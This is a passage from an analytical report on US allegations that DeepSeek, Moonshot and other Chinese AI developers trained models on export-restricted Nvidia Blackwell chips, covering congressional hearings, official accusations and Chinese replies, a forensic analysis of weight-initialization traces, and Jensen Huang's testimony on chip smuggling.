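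Warren was right to say "may have", because BIS had not said whether Chinese subsidiaries had bought any chips, or how many. In her March letter with Jim Banks, she had complained about criminals deceiving sellers, but this time she blamed the government for leaving sellers unsure of the law. Neither senator named DeepSeek in the remarks Alper reported.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he said BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". But he also called his enforcement unit "overburdened", according to the congressional news service Legis1, and asked for another $215 million. That would nearly double BIS's budget, to $450 million, and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

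Bill Huizenga, who had opened the February hearing with DeepSeek, now pressed Kessler on the guidance. According to Legis1, he was concerned that it appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had obtained "through smuggling or other loopholes". His worry about loopholes is well founded, since the passage on data centers does seem to let companies keep chips they bought through the gap. He was probably wrong about smuggling, unless BIS interprets "bona fide" very generously. BIS could have settled the point by stating that the passage did not cover smuggled chips, but Legis1 does not report that Kessler said this.

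Kessler was more definite with Young Kim, a California Republican who chairs the subcommittee on East Asia. Kim had raised concerns about Chinese companies getting US-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries and chip factories (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). Kessler replied that it "would absolutely be a violation" if a factory made advanced AI chips for a front company acting for a Chinese one, Wang and LaMattina reported in *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*. This answer was about companies like Taiwan's TSMC making chips to a customer's design, so it doesn't show whether Kessler thought anyone had diverted finished Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

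Legis1 also reported that BIS had approved about $10 billion of H200 licences, although very few of the chips had shipped.

### DeepSeek and the trade blacklist

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. In June, Reuters had reported that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that it had flagged as national security risks. People close to the matter said the aim was to avoid tension with Beijing.

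If the report is right, the administration was concerned enough about DeepSeek to consider listing it, but held back at least partly for diplomatic reasons. That is relevant to interpreting Commerce's silence about the February allegation. However, Wang and LaMattina do not mention smuggled chips in their account of the report, and officials had other complaints about DeepSeek, including distillation and its alleged help to the military.

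A listing would have made little difference to DeepSeek's access to Blackwells, which it could not lawfully import anyway. It would have mattered more for H200s and for the many less advanced American products that Chinese companies can buy without a licence.

### Moolenaar's letter of 6 August

John Moolenaar, whose January letter had been largely about DeepSeek, wrote to Kessler on 6 August (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He thanked Kessler for clarifying the rules on Chinese-owned buyers, which he called "a critical step". He did not mention the passage about existing chips, so his response to the guidance was rather different from that of Huizenga, a fellow Republican who also wanted stricter controls.

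Moolenaar was mainly concerned about a second rule that the May 2025 announcement had put in doubt, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. It tells chip factories to presume that chips made with 16-nanometre or newer technology are restricted AI chips, unless an exception applies. Before then, a customer could get around the restrictions by lying about what a chip was for. Huawei had used a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, to order about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in this way.

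The rule depends on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule. A factory could therefore argue that BIS stopped enforcing the rule when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and others had kept following the rule. He still wanted BIS to remove the doubt, either by issuing more guidance like that of 31 May or by formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule and writing a new requirement. He also asked BIS to brief staff by 31 August, including on any diversion it had found.

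His letter names Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC but not DeepSeek. The coverage of the hearing by Legis1 and by Wang and LaMattina includes no remark by Kessler about DeepSeek. More than three months after V4 came out, the officials and lawmakers debating Chinese possession of Blackwells were arguing mostly about rules, and none of them had publicly pursued the February allegation further.

### The White House accuses Moonshot

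The administration was much more open about another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and said that only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were more capable overall. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and using Blackwell chips.

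According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that this was "likely to train its AI models".

| | DeepSeek, 23 February | Moonshot, 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Unnamed senior official, speaking to Reuters | Michael Kratsios, in a public post |
| Chips | Blackwell, type not stated | GB300 |
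| Number | Not stated | Not stated |
| Location | Likely Inner Mongolia | Thailand for the chips it accessed; not stated for the servers it acquired |
| How the company got them | Official declined to say | "Acquired" and "accessed"; no seller or route |
| Used for training? | Yes | Likely |
| Published evidence | None | None |

Kratsios gave more detail than the official in February about the hardware and how Moonshot got access to it. He also made the claim under his own name, so Congress or a court could ask him to defend it. He was firm that Moonshot had obtained and used the chips, but unsure what it had used them for. The February official had been firm that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells, though unsure where the chips were.

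The distinction between "acquired" and "accessed" matters in law. If a Chinese company acquired GB300 servers anywhere, someone needed a licence, at least under the reading that BIS had just confirmed. If Moonshot only rented time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand, there may have been no violation. Quartz's summary obscures this distinction by saying that Moonshot acquired servers in Thailand. The headline in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also says that Moonshot got round Chinese import controls. That would be true only if the servers had entered China, and Kratsios did not say in his statement that they had.

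The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* noted that Kratsios published no evidence, and that Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond. The Chinese embassy did not respond to Reuters either. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so outsiders could not check them for hardware traces, as Unemployment Labs did in November.

Jensen Huang called open models like Kimi "excellent" and urged the US to embrace them, but in the remarks The Next Web reported, he did not address where Moonshot got its GB300s.

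The same week, BIS, the responsible agency, made a statement, which it had not done in February. A spokesperson told The Information that BIS was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting access to advanced American AI chips. An administration official said that talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were at an early stage. "Firms like Moonshot" could easily include DeepSeek, but the spokesperson is not reported to have named it, and the investigation alone does not show that any firm obtained the chips.

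Kratsios's claim makes the February allegation slightly more plausible because it suggests that Chinese developers could obtain Blackwells, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek's own chips. It also raises the question of why nobody in the administration had made the claim about DeepSeek under their own name. Officials may have had weaker evidence about DeepSeek or stronger reasons to protect it, or they may have been avoiding a quarrel over the company before the Beijing trip in May.

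### Beijing's answer on distillation

The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that stole American intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET, which translated the reply, described it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the claim that Moonshot had distilled American models.

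The spokesperson said the US accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. Unlike the embassy in its February statement, the spokesperson disputed facts as well as policy. The ministry argued that the accusations were not believable because Chinese models come out very soon after the leading American ones and some Chinese models are already among the best in the world.

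Neither of the ministry's points is very convincing. The first is presumably that a few weeks or months is too little time to copy a model. But distillation saves time, and a developer can do it during post-training, after the main training run, so one would also expect a short interval if distillation had happened. A distilled model also need not be worse than every model it learned from, because its developer can collect outputs from several rivals and add its own research.

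The ministry also argued that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and that big multinationals considered the technique normal. It cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked their government not to cut them off from open Chinese models. Kratsios had called distillation legitimate in general and objected to doing it covertly and on a large scale to copy proprietary models, so the ministry's argument would answer a general objection to distillation but not his.

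The ministry's spokesperson said that the Americans had no evidence, but did not explicitly deny that Moonshot had distilled American models. CSET slightly overstates this when it says that the ministry "flatly rejects" the idea that Chinese companies did so.

The ministry did not mention chips, which is understandable because the question, as published, was only about distillation and possible sanctions. But Kratsios had made both accusations in one post, and the ministry could have called the chip claim baseless in the same reply.

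### The September advisory and the embassy

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally made the distillation claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek first in a list of six companies, with Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the companies got past blocks by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is, using a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

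The agencies' summary links DeepSeek's distillation to R1 and V3. In February the unnamed official had said that the coming model, V4, probably relied on distillation too. The advisory supports a similar claim about older models, but not the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells. The US government treated its two complaints differently, since three agencies had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation while the chip allegation still came from only one anonymous official.

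The Chinese embassy responded the next day in *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said the US was "hyping" distillation in a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", and that "China firmly rejects it". Liu added that Chinese AI was built on self-reliance and scientific strength.

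Sputnik summarised this as calling the accusations unfounded, which is the natural reading, though Liu's "it" could also refer to the attack or the hype. The quoted remarks include no response to the agencies' details, such as the proxies and shared subscriptions, and nothing specific about DeepSeek. The embassy rejected the accusation in stronger language than the Ministry of Commerce had used, but with less argument.

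### The order to remove DeepSeek

US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had, according to a notice made public on 19 October and printed in the Federal Register the next day. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, but it exempts national security systems.

The order was months old by then. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives its release date as 24 July, which fits the Associated Press's "late July", while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception. If it was issued on 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public knew about the order.

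Mullin gave these grounds:

- DeepSeek keeps user data on servers in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems.
- Its own service collects personal information and may track users, and what officials type into it could give China useful intelligence.
- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".
- Researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app.

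Most of these concern DeepSeek's own service. An agency that downloaded the weights and ran them on its own computers would not send its prompts to Hangzhou. The case for removing other companies' products therefore depends more on the possibility of hidden flaws in the models, which is cautiously worded as "may contain."

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson describes banned chips as one of the grounds for the order. That is to be expected, because an order about safe software doesn't depend on where a supplier got its hardware. Bot Mutiny points out that Mullin did not cite the September advisory on distillation either, but he had signed the order before the advisory came out. The order therefore does not confirm the February allegation, though it was Washington's strongest public step against DeepSeek since then.

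Mao Ning responded for the Foreign Ministry on 20 October. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports that she objected to overstretching the concept of national security and to politicising science, technology and trade, as the embassy had in February. She added, "We will resolutely safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies." Her remarks addressed US policy, and she did not say that DeepSeek's data was safe from the Chinese authorities or that its app was secure.

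The Ministry of Commerce went further the same day, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). It demanded that the United States withdraw the restrictions at once and accused it of using national security as a pretext. It also said that Chinese AI companies had consistently provided safe and reliable services and had "complied with the laws of the countries where they operate".

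Taken literally, the part about obeying the law comes closer to addressing the chip allegation than anything else in these statements. If DeepSeek counts as operating in the United States, always obeying local law would rule out using smuggled Blackwells. But the ministry was answering an order about cybersecurity and data, and had just mentioned China's own laws on those subjects, so it probably meant that Chinese companies follow local rules on user data. If the ministry had wanted to deny the smuggling, it would hardly have done so this indirectly.

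DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

### Did China deny distillation more directly than the chips?

Chinese officials called the distillation claims groundless in April, said in the summer that there was no evidence for them, and "firmly" rejected them in September. On the allegation that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, they had objected to US policy and said they were not familiar with the story.

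Part of the difference may come from how the Americans made the accusations. Cabinet members and intelligence agencies repeatedly talked about distillation and threatened sanctions over it, which gave Beijing more reason to respond than a chip allegation from one anonymous official did. But this does not explain the response to Kratsios, a named official who made both claims at once. China answered his claim about distillation and did not address the one about chips.

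National pride is not a good explanation either. The Ministry of Commerce praised Chinese companies for their self-reliance, and depending on smuggled American chips would embarrass those companies at least as much as distillation would.

A better explanation is that Beijing does not accept that the US has the right to decide which chips a Chinese company may use. Denying that DeepSeek had Blackwells would imply that having them was wrong. Distillation is easier to argue about because Beijing can say that everyone does it. It is also harder to prove publicly, since most of the evidence is in American companies' private records, whereas a court case or an inspection could show that a particular chip had gone to China.

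Chinese officials rejected the distillation claims without answering the details, so they could evidently have rejected the chip claim just as easily, even if they knew little about what DeepSeek had done. They did not reject it, which makes it slightly more likely that they thought it was true, or at least feared that somebody might prove it. This is weak evidence because their objection to the export controls themselves would have been enough to keep them from arguing about whether DeepSeek had broken them.

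## November 2026: a test of DeepSeek's published model weights

On 12 November 2026, almost nine months after the February allegation, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published the first technical evidence for it. He had analysed the weights that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released, and found patterns that match Blackwell chips. His group, Unemployment Labs, used no leaked documents or inside sources, so others can repeat the work on the same files.

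### How a chip leaves a trace in a model

Before training begins, the developer has to give every weight a starting value. Developers generally use random numbers, because weights that all started equal would tend to change in the same way and never develop different functions. A formula calculates these numbers from another number, called a seed, so they aren't truly random. The same seed gives the same numbers every time, which lets engineers repeat an experiment.

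A GPU fills in billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among threads, which work in parallel. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains how this works in PyTorch, the training software that DePue examined. Each thread has its own list of random numbers, which depends on the seed. Thread 1 fills the first position, thread 2 the second, and so on. After the last thread's position, thread 1 fills the next one with the second number on its list.

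The number of threads therefore affects where each number ends up. Suppose one chip has three threads and another has four, and both use the same seed. Thread A's list begins 0.2, −0.5, 0.7. Thread B's begins −0.1, 0.9, 0.4, thread C's 0.6, −0.3, −0.8, and thread D's 0.1, 0.5, −0.2. The first eight weights would be:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
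| Three threads | 0.2 (A) | −0.1 (B) | 0.6 (C) | −0.5 (A) | 0.9 (B) | −0.3 (C) | 0.7 (A) | 0.4 (B) |
| Four threads | 0.2 (A) | −0.1 (B) | 0.6 (C) | 0.1 (D) | −0.5 (A) | 0.9 (B) | −0.3 (C) | 0.5 (D) |

The two chips produce the same values only in the first three positions. Anyone who knows the seed and finds −0.5 in position 4 can tell that the three-thread chip filled in the weights.

PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of a chip's processor cores (streaming multiprocessors) if there are enough weights to fill. That makes 270,336 threads on an H800, which has 132 cores, and 303,104 on a B200, which has 148.

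Training then changes nearly all of the starting values, but some stay almost exactly the same. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and some of these tokens never appear in the training text, so training barely changes their rows. The other weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values.

### How the search worked

DePue did not know DeepSeek's seed, so he searched for the seed and the thread count together. For each combination, he calculated the starting values it would have produced and measured how closely they resembled the traces in the published weights. He then tested the best-fitting combination on weights he had kept out of the search. A combination that had fitted the first weights by luck would be unlikely to fit the others.

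Even a weak relationship can be convincing if it holds across enough weights. Two unrelated lists of *n* numbers typically have a correlation of about 1/√*n* just by chance. For 100 million weights, that is 0.0001. If the published weights had a correlation of only 0.01 with the predicted starting values, that would be 100 times the typical chance result, or 100 sigma. (These figures are only an illustration.)

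DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations, so some wrong ones were bound to fit fairly well. He expected the best match arising by chance to reach about 8 sigma. That estimate is slightly cautious, because a normal distribution produces a result above 7.3 sigma about once in 7 trillion tries.

### What DePue found

| DeepSeek model | Cores | Threads | Nvidia chips with this layout |
|---|---|---|---|
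| V3 (December 2024) | 132 | 270,336 | H800, H100 SXM, H200 (Hopper) |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 | 303,104 | B200, B300 (Blackwell) |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 | 311,296 | GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) |

The V3 result is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. It can't show whether DeepSeek also used H100s, which Nvidia denied in June 2025, because the two chips leave the same trace.

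DePue also matched four models from three other Chinese companies to Blackwell chips: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. The K3 result fits the White House's accusation in July that Moonshot had used GB300s. All three companies' earlier models match Hopper, as do the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. He found no trace of Nvidia chips in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained on another kind of chip.

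### How strong are the matches?

The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test that DePue reported reached 20 sigma. Figures this high rule out coincidence, but not an error in his code or another chip that leaves the same trace, because sigma measures only how unlikely a coincidence is.

DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and its results matched their statements every time. One of the models he read was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia had said it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and the weights match a chip with 152 cores.

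DePue also tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports his results. Using ordinary PyTorch on a B300, he reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, including 445 that matched bit for bit. He could not reproduce the rows on an H100. For Kimi K3, he reproduced all 13 surviving rows on a GB200.

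The only other hardware that DePue identified as a possible source is AMD's MI300X. It normally arranges the numbers differently, but it produces the same layout as a Blackwell chip if a developer sets it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To distinguish between Nvidia and AMD chips, DePue used a calculation that they carry out very slightly differently. Their results differed for 377 of V4-Flash's values. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases, AMD's in none, and neither in 14.

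The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro. DePue still considers AMD very unlikely, because DeepSeek would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. The MI300X is also restricted from export to China, so using it wouldn't have avoided the legal problem.

A programmer could also imitate Blackwell's layout on other hardware, but DeepSeek had no plausible reason to fake evidence that it had used restricted chips.

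The case for V4-Flash is therefore very strong. The case for V4-Pro is good but somewhat weaker, because DePue did not report recreating its starting values on a physical chip and could not rule out AMD chips.

### Started on Blackwell, or trained on it?

The trace shows which kind of chip created the starting weights. A developer can create these weights very quickly on a few chips, then copy them to a different cluster and do all of the training there. DePue's evidence therefore shows only that DeepSeek had access to some Blackwells when it started work on V4.

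Usually, though, creating the starting weights is the first step of the training program and runs on the machines that will do the rest. The 24 models with known hardware support this. DePue's method detects the kind of chip a model was started on, and each time it matched the hardware the developer said it had used to train or build the model. These matches don't rule out exceptions, because even if one developer in ten started its models on a different kind of chip, 24 matches in a row would happen about 8 percent of the time. A company with few Blackwells and many older chips might also have more reason than most to divide the work between them.

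A single model can involve both generations of chips. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from its Hopper period, but a small part of the model, presumably added later on newer machines, matches the B200 or B300. But *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch instead of extending V3, so the trace comes from the beginning of V4's own training.

Huawei said in April that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training. Given DePue's results, that part almost certainly did not include the start of training, but the results would look the same if Huawei's chips had taken over at a later stage, such as post-training.

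DeepSeek very likely did at least some of V4's main training on Blackwells, since a company with access to them would normally want to use them for the most expensive part of the work. The trace cannot show how much of the training ran on Blackwells.

### How many chips V4-Pro needed

DePue estimated the size of the cluster from the amount of computation used in training. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each training token, where the active parameters are the weights that the model uses for that token. About two of the six operations are for making a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust the weight.

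For V4-Pro:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

To estimate how fast the chips would have done this, DePue assumed that they ran at 35 percent of their top speed, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. A GB200's top speed is about 5,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and about half that with 16-bit numbers.

V3's training run helps show which of these speeds to use. The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Its main training stage took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, so each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 17 percent of the chip's FP8 speed, or 35 percent of its 16-bit speed. DePue's 35 percent is therefore realistic if it refers to 16-bit speed, even for a developer that does much of its training in FP8.

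A GB200 working at 35 percent of 2,500 trillion does 875 trillion operations a second:

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.75 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 3.1 million GPU-hours

Finishing in two months would take about 2,100 chips, and finishing in three months about 1,400. DePue's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500, with a range of 750 to 6,000. For V4-Flash he estimates 1,000 to 1,500. As a check, he applied the same arithmetic to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips; DeepSeek had used 2,048.

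Antipov gives higher figures from the same investigation, about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3, so DePue seems to have changed his estimates. He has said he isn't confident in them. They depend heavily on how long training took, which DeepSeek has not disclosed.

The estimates are compatible with the "several thousand" Blackwells that The Information's sources described in December 2025, but they do not corroborate that figure. DePue assumed that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, and he could have done the same calculation for any model of that size, even if its developer owned none.

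### Where could DeepSeek have used them?

Unemployment Labs says the findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. A B300 produces the same starting values whether it is in Malaysia or Inner Mongolia.

DePue estimated that V4-Pro's cluster would have cost $140 million to $175 million to buy. He used a price of about $70,000 per chip, based on a Wall Street Journal report that a data center project in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwells for the Chinese company ByteDance to use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. V4-Pro's cluster would have been about 7 percent of the size of the one in Malaysia. If ByteDance could arrange to use that many Blackwells without bringing them into China, DeepSeek could probably have arranged to use 2,500.

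Renting would also have been much cheaper than buying for a single model. Even at $4 an hour, twice the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3's H800s, 3.1 million GPU-hours would cost about $12 million. Buying makes more sense for a company that plans to use the chips for years, as DeepSeek presumably does.

The two V4 models also seem to have started on different types of machine. V4-Flash's trace fits the eight-chip servers that, according to The Information's sources, smugglers preferred. V4-Pro's trace matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in much heavier 72-chip racks. A cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 chips would fill roughly 28 to 35 of these racks.

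Smugglers could still have taken the racks apart, and DeepSeek might have used only one GB200 machine to create the starting weights. But V4-Pro's trace fits the December account of smuggled eight-chip servers less well than V4-Flash's does. DeepSeek may have used smuggled servers for one model and rented racks for the other, or rented both, and the weights can't show which of these possibilities is true.

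### Comparison with the February allegation

| Claim by the US official in February | What DePue's analysis adds |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwells | Very strong evidence that it started V4-Flash on them and good evidence for V4-Pro; training on them is very likely but not proven |
| The chips are probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia | No evidence either way |
| DeepSeek will remove technical indicators of American chips | DeepSeek left at least one in place |
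| The model probably relied on distillation of American models | No evidence either way |

The official made the first claim two months before DeepSeek published V4's weights, so the US government cannot have got it from an analysis like DePue's. Nor can The Information's six sources, who described Blackwells in December, have relied on one. The official and the sources seem to have had real knowledge of DeepSeek's hardware.

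This also makes the claim about Inner Mongolia slightly more credible. The official was less sure of it, and someone could know that DeepSeek was using Blackwells without knowing where they were. A person who had seen a rental contract, for example, would have been right about the chips but had no reason to think they were in China.

The prediction about technical indicators was at least partly wrong. DeepSeek did not name its training chips in the V4 report, but it left the trace in the weights. It could easily have overwritten the rows for unused tokens without affecting how the model works. The weaker traces in the other weights would have been much harder to remove. DeepSeek probably did not know that these traces could identify a chip, since DePue published his method more than six months after V4's release.

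Other developers now know about the test. A company that wants to hide its hardware can create a model's starting weights on an older chip or have its software put the random numbers in a different order. The absence of a Blackwell trace in future models will therefore be weaker evidence that their developers had no Blackwells.

DePue's findings do not contradict anything Nvidia had said about Blackwells, but they make it very hard to believe the broader denial that some news outlets wrongly attributed to the company in December.

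### Replication, coverage and replies

DePue put his checking code and samples of the weights on GitHub. His main result for V4-Flash should be much easier to confirm than it was to find, because he had to search trillions of combinations, while someone who has the seed needs to test only one, on a B300 that they can rent. But according to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all of DePue's conclusions by 16 November.

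The most obvious criticism is that DePue overstated the findings. In a post on X, quoted in the Polish computer magazine PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), he announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had "built their newest models" on Blackwells. In the summary of his report, he wrote more carefully that the trace "supports, without proving," the inference that Blackwells did the training, but in his list of main findings he described the six models as reading as "Blackwell-trained". "Conclusive" is a reasonable description of the evidence about V4-Flash's starting weights, but not of the evidence about its training. PC Format described the evidence as only circumstantial.

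Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, by contrast, called the findings strong evidence that the companies had used Blackwells for training. That is a fair judgment of what probably happened. The article also called it an "open secret" in the industry that Blackwells find their way into China, "whether physically or virtually", though using a chip remotely does not bring it into China.

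Some analysts had already assumed that such chips were being used. Two days before DePue published, China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that Chinese companies were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models". He thought that they might have smuggled the chips in or used them in data centers abroad. DePue's work gives good support to the claim that four companies used such chips, but doesn't indicate which of the two routes they took.

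Neither Nvidia nor DeepSeek is known to have replied publicly to the report in English. DeepSeek may have answered in Chinese, and it is unclear whether anyone has asked the Chinese government about DePue's findings. Nvidia could not have learned from the weights which customer had bought the chips, so the company may have had little to add.

DeepSeek could settle most of the remaining questions by saying where it trained V4. On 16 November, four days after the report came out, the Commerce Department announced rules against remote access to such chips abroad (Wright 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*). If DeepSeek had rented Blackwells this way, the announcement made that more awkward to disclose, because it could have lost access to the chips by naming the data center.

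## November and December 2026: Nvidia, new US rules and China's answer

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive around 12 November 2026, the day DePue published his analysis of DeepSeek's weights. Nothing suggests that one event led to the other. Jensen Huang had admitted to an extramarital affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. US officials think she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to The New Indian Express's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and Beijing rejects it.

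The affair matters to the chip question because US export law depends heavily on what a seller knew about its buyers. Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with an executive of a company that had imported billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. The relationship made lawmakers less willing to accept that he didn't know where the hardware went, though it doesn't show that she told him.

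### Huang's departure and return

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over as interim chief executive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the company's chair said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back. Days later, on 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, a day after President Trump wrote that he hoped it would, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

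Nvidia announced that the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and that his return posed "no national security risk", a judgment the board based on what senior US officials had told it. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Neither Nvidia nor Trump published the grounds for these assurances. A committee of independent directors was still carrying out the board's own investigation, which it had begun after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang.

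Trump also told Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of whether it had complied with export controls. The only investigation Nvidia's announcement mentions is the one into the intelligence effort. It also says a second new committee of independent directors will "oversee" trade compliance, which could mean examining past sales or only supervising future ones. Nvidia also said it would hire a chief compliance officer who reports to a board committee, which should make it easier to stop a doubtful sale that the chief executive wants.

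Accounts of the White House's role in Huang's return differ slightly. Curi (2026) reported in *Willful blindness* that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said Vice President Vance had called the board to urge it to bring Huang back. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told senators that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board and that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. In both accounts, the administration helped reinstate the head of a company whose exports it was responsible for policing.

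### What Huang now says about smuggling

On 1 December Huang answered questions under oath from two House committees for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position that there had been little or no smuggling into China.

Huang reportedly conceded less than that. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, Huang said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny them, and he would not stand by his earlier statements that chips had not been diverted. Tangermann also writes that Huang admitted Nvidia itself had smuggled the chips, but the remarks he quotes don't support this, because in them Huang accepts only that smugglers move Nvidia's products.

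In his prepared statement, which Curi describes, Huang still defended Nvidia on three points:

- Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge".
- He believed that Nvidia had followed the export control laws.
- He believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them to China, or would do so.

The first point is worth little because Huang could not answer several of the committees' questions about Megaspeed. He did not know or could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to the company, whether it had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made on it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also could not say why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Nvidia stopped because it suspected diversion, his statement about Megaspeed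 would look much worse, but Nvidia could have had an ordinary commercial reason.

Megaspeed was a very large buyer, and the committee pointed out that Huang had had 27 days to prepare. The head of a company as large as Nvidia might not know such details about most customers, however. Mast said that if Huang was telling the truth, he had shown "willful blindness" to the military uses of Nvidia's chips. The phrase resembles the rule that officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. But Mast's statement was a politician's opinion, and no court or agency had made such a finding.

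Two days later Huang went further in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and Feldman. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

This is almost the opposite of Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The supply chain was already complicated then, because server makers, resellers and data center companies can all handle a chip between Nvidia and its user. Nvidia may well not have known where particular chips ended up. That was a reason to avoid confident assurances, but Huang had given them for years.

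In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors. Huang told the senators, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). The dispute is about what Huang knew at the time.

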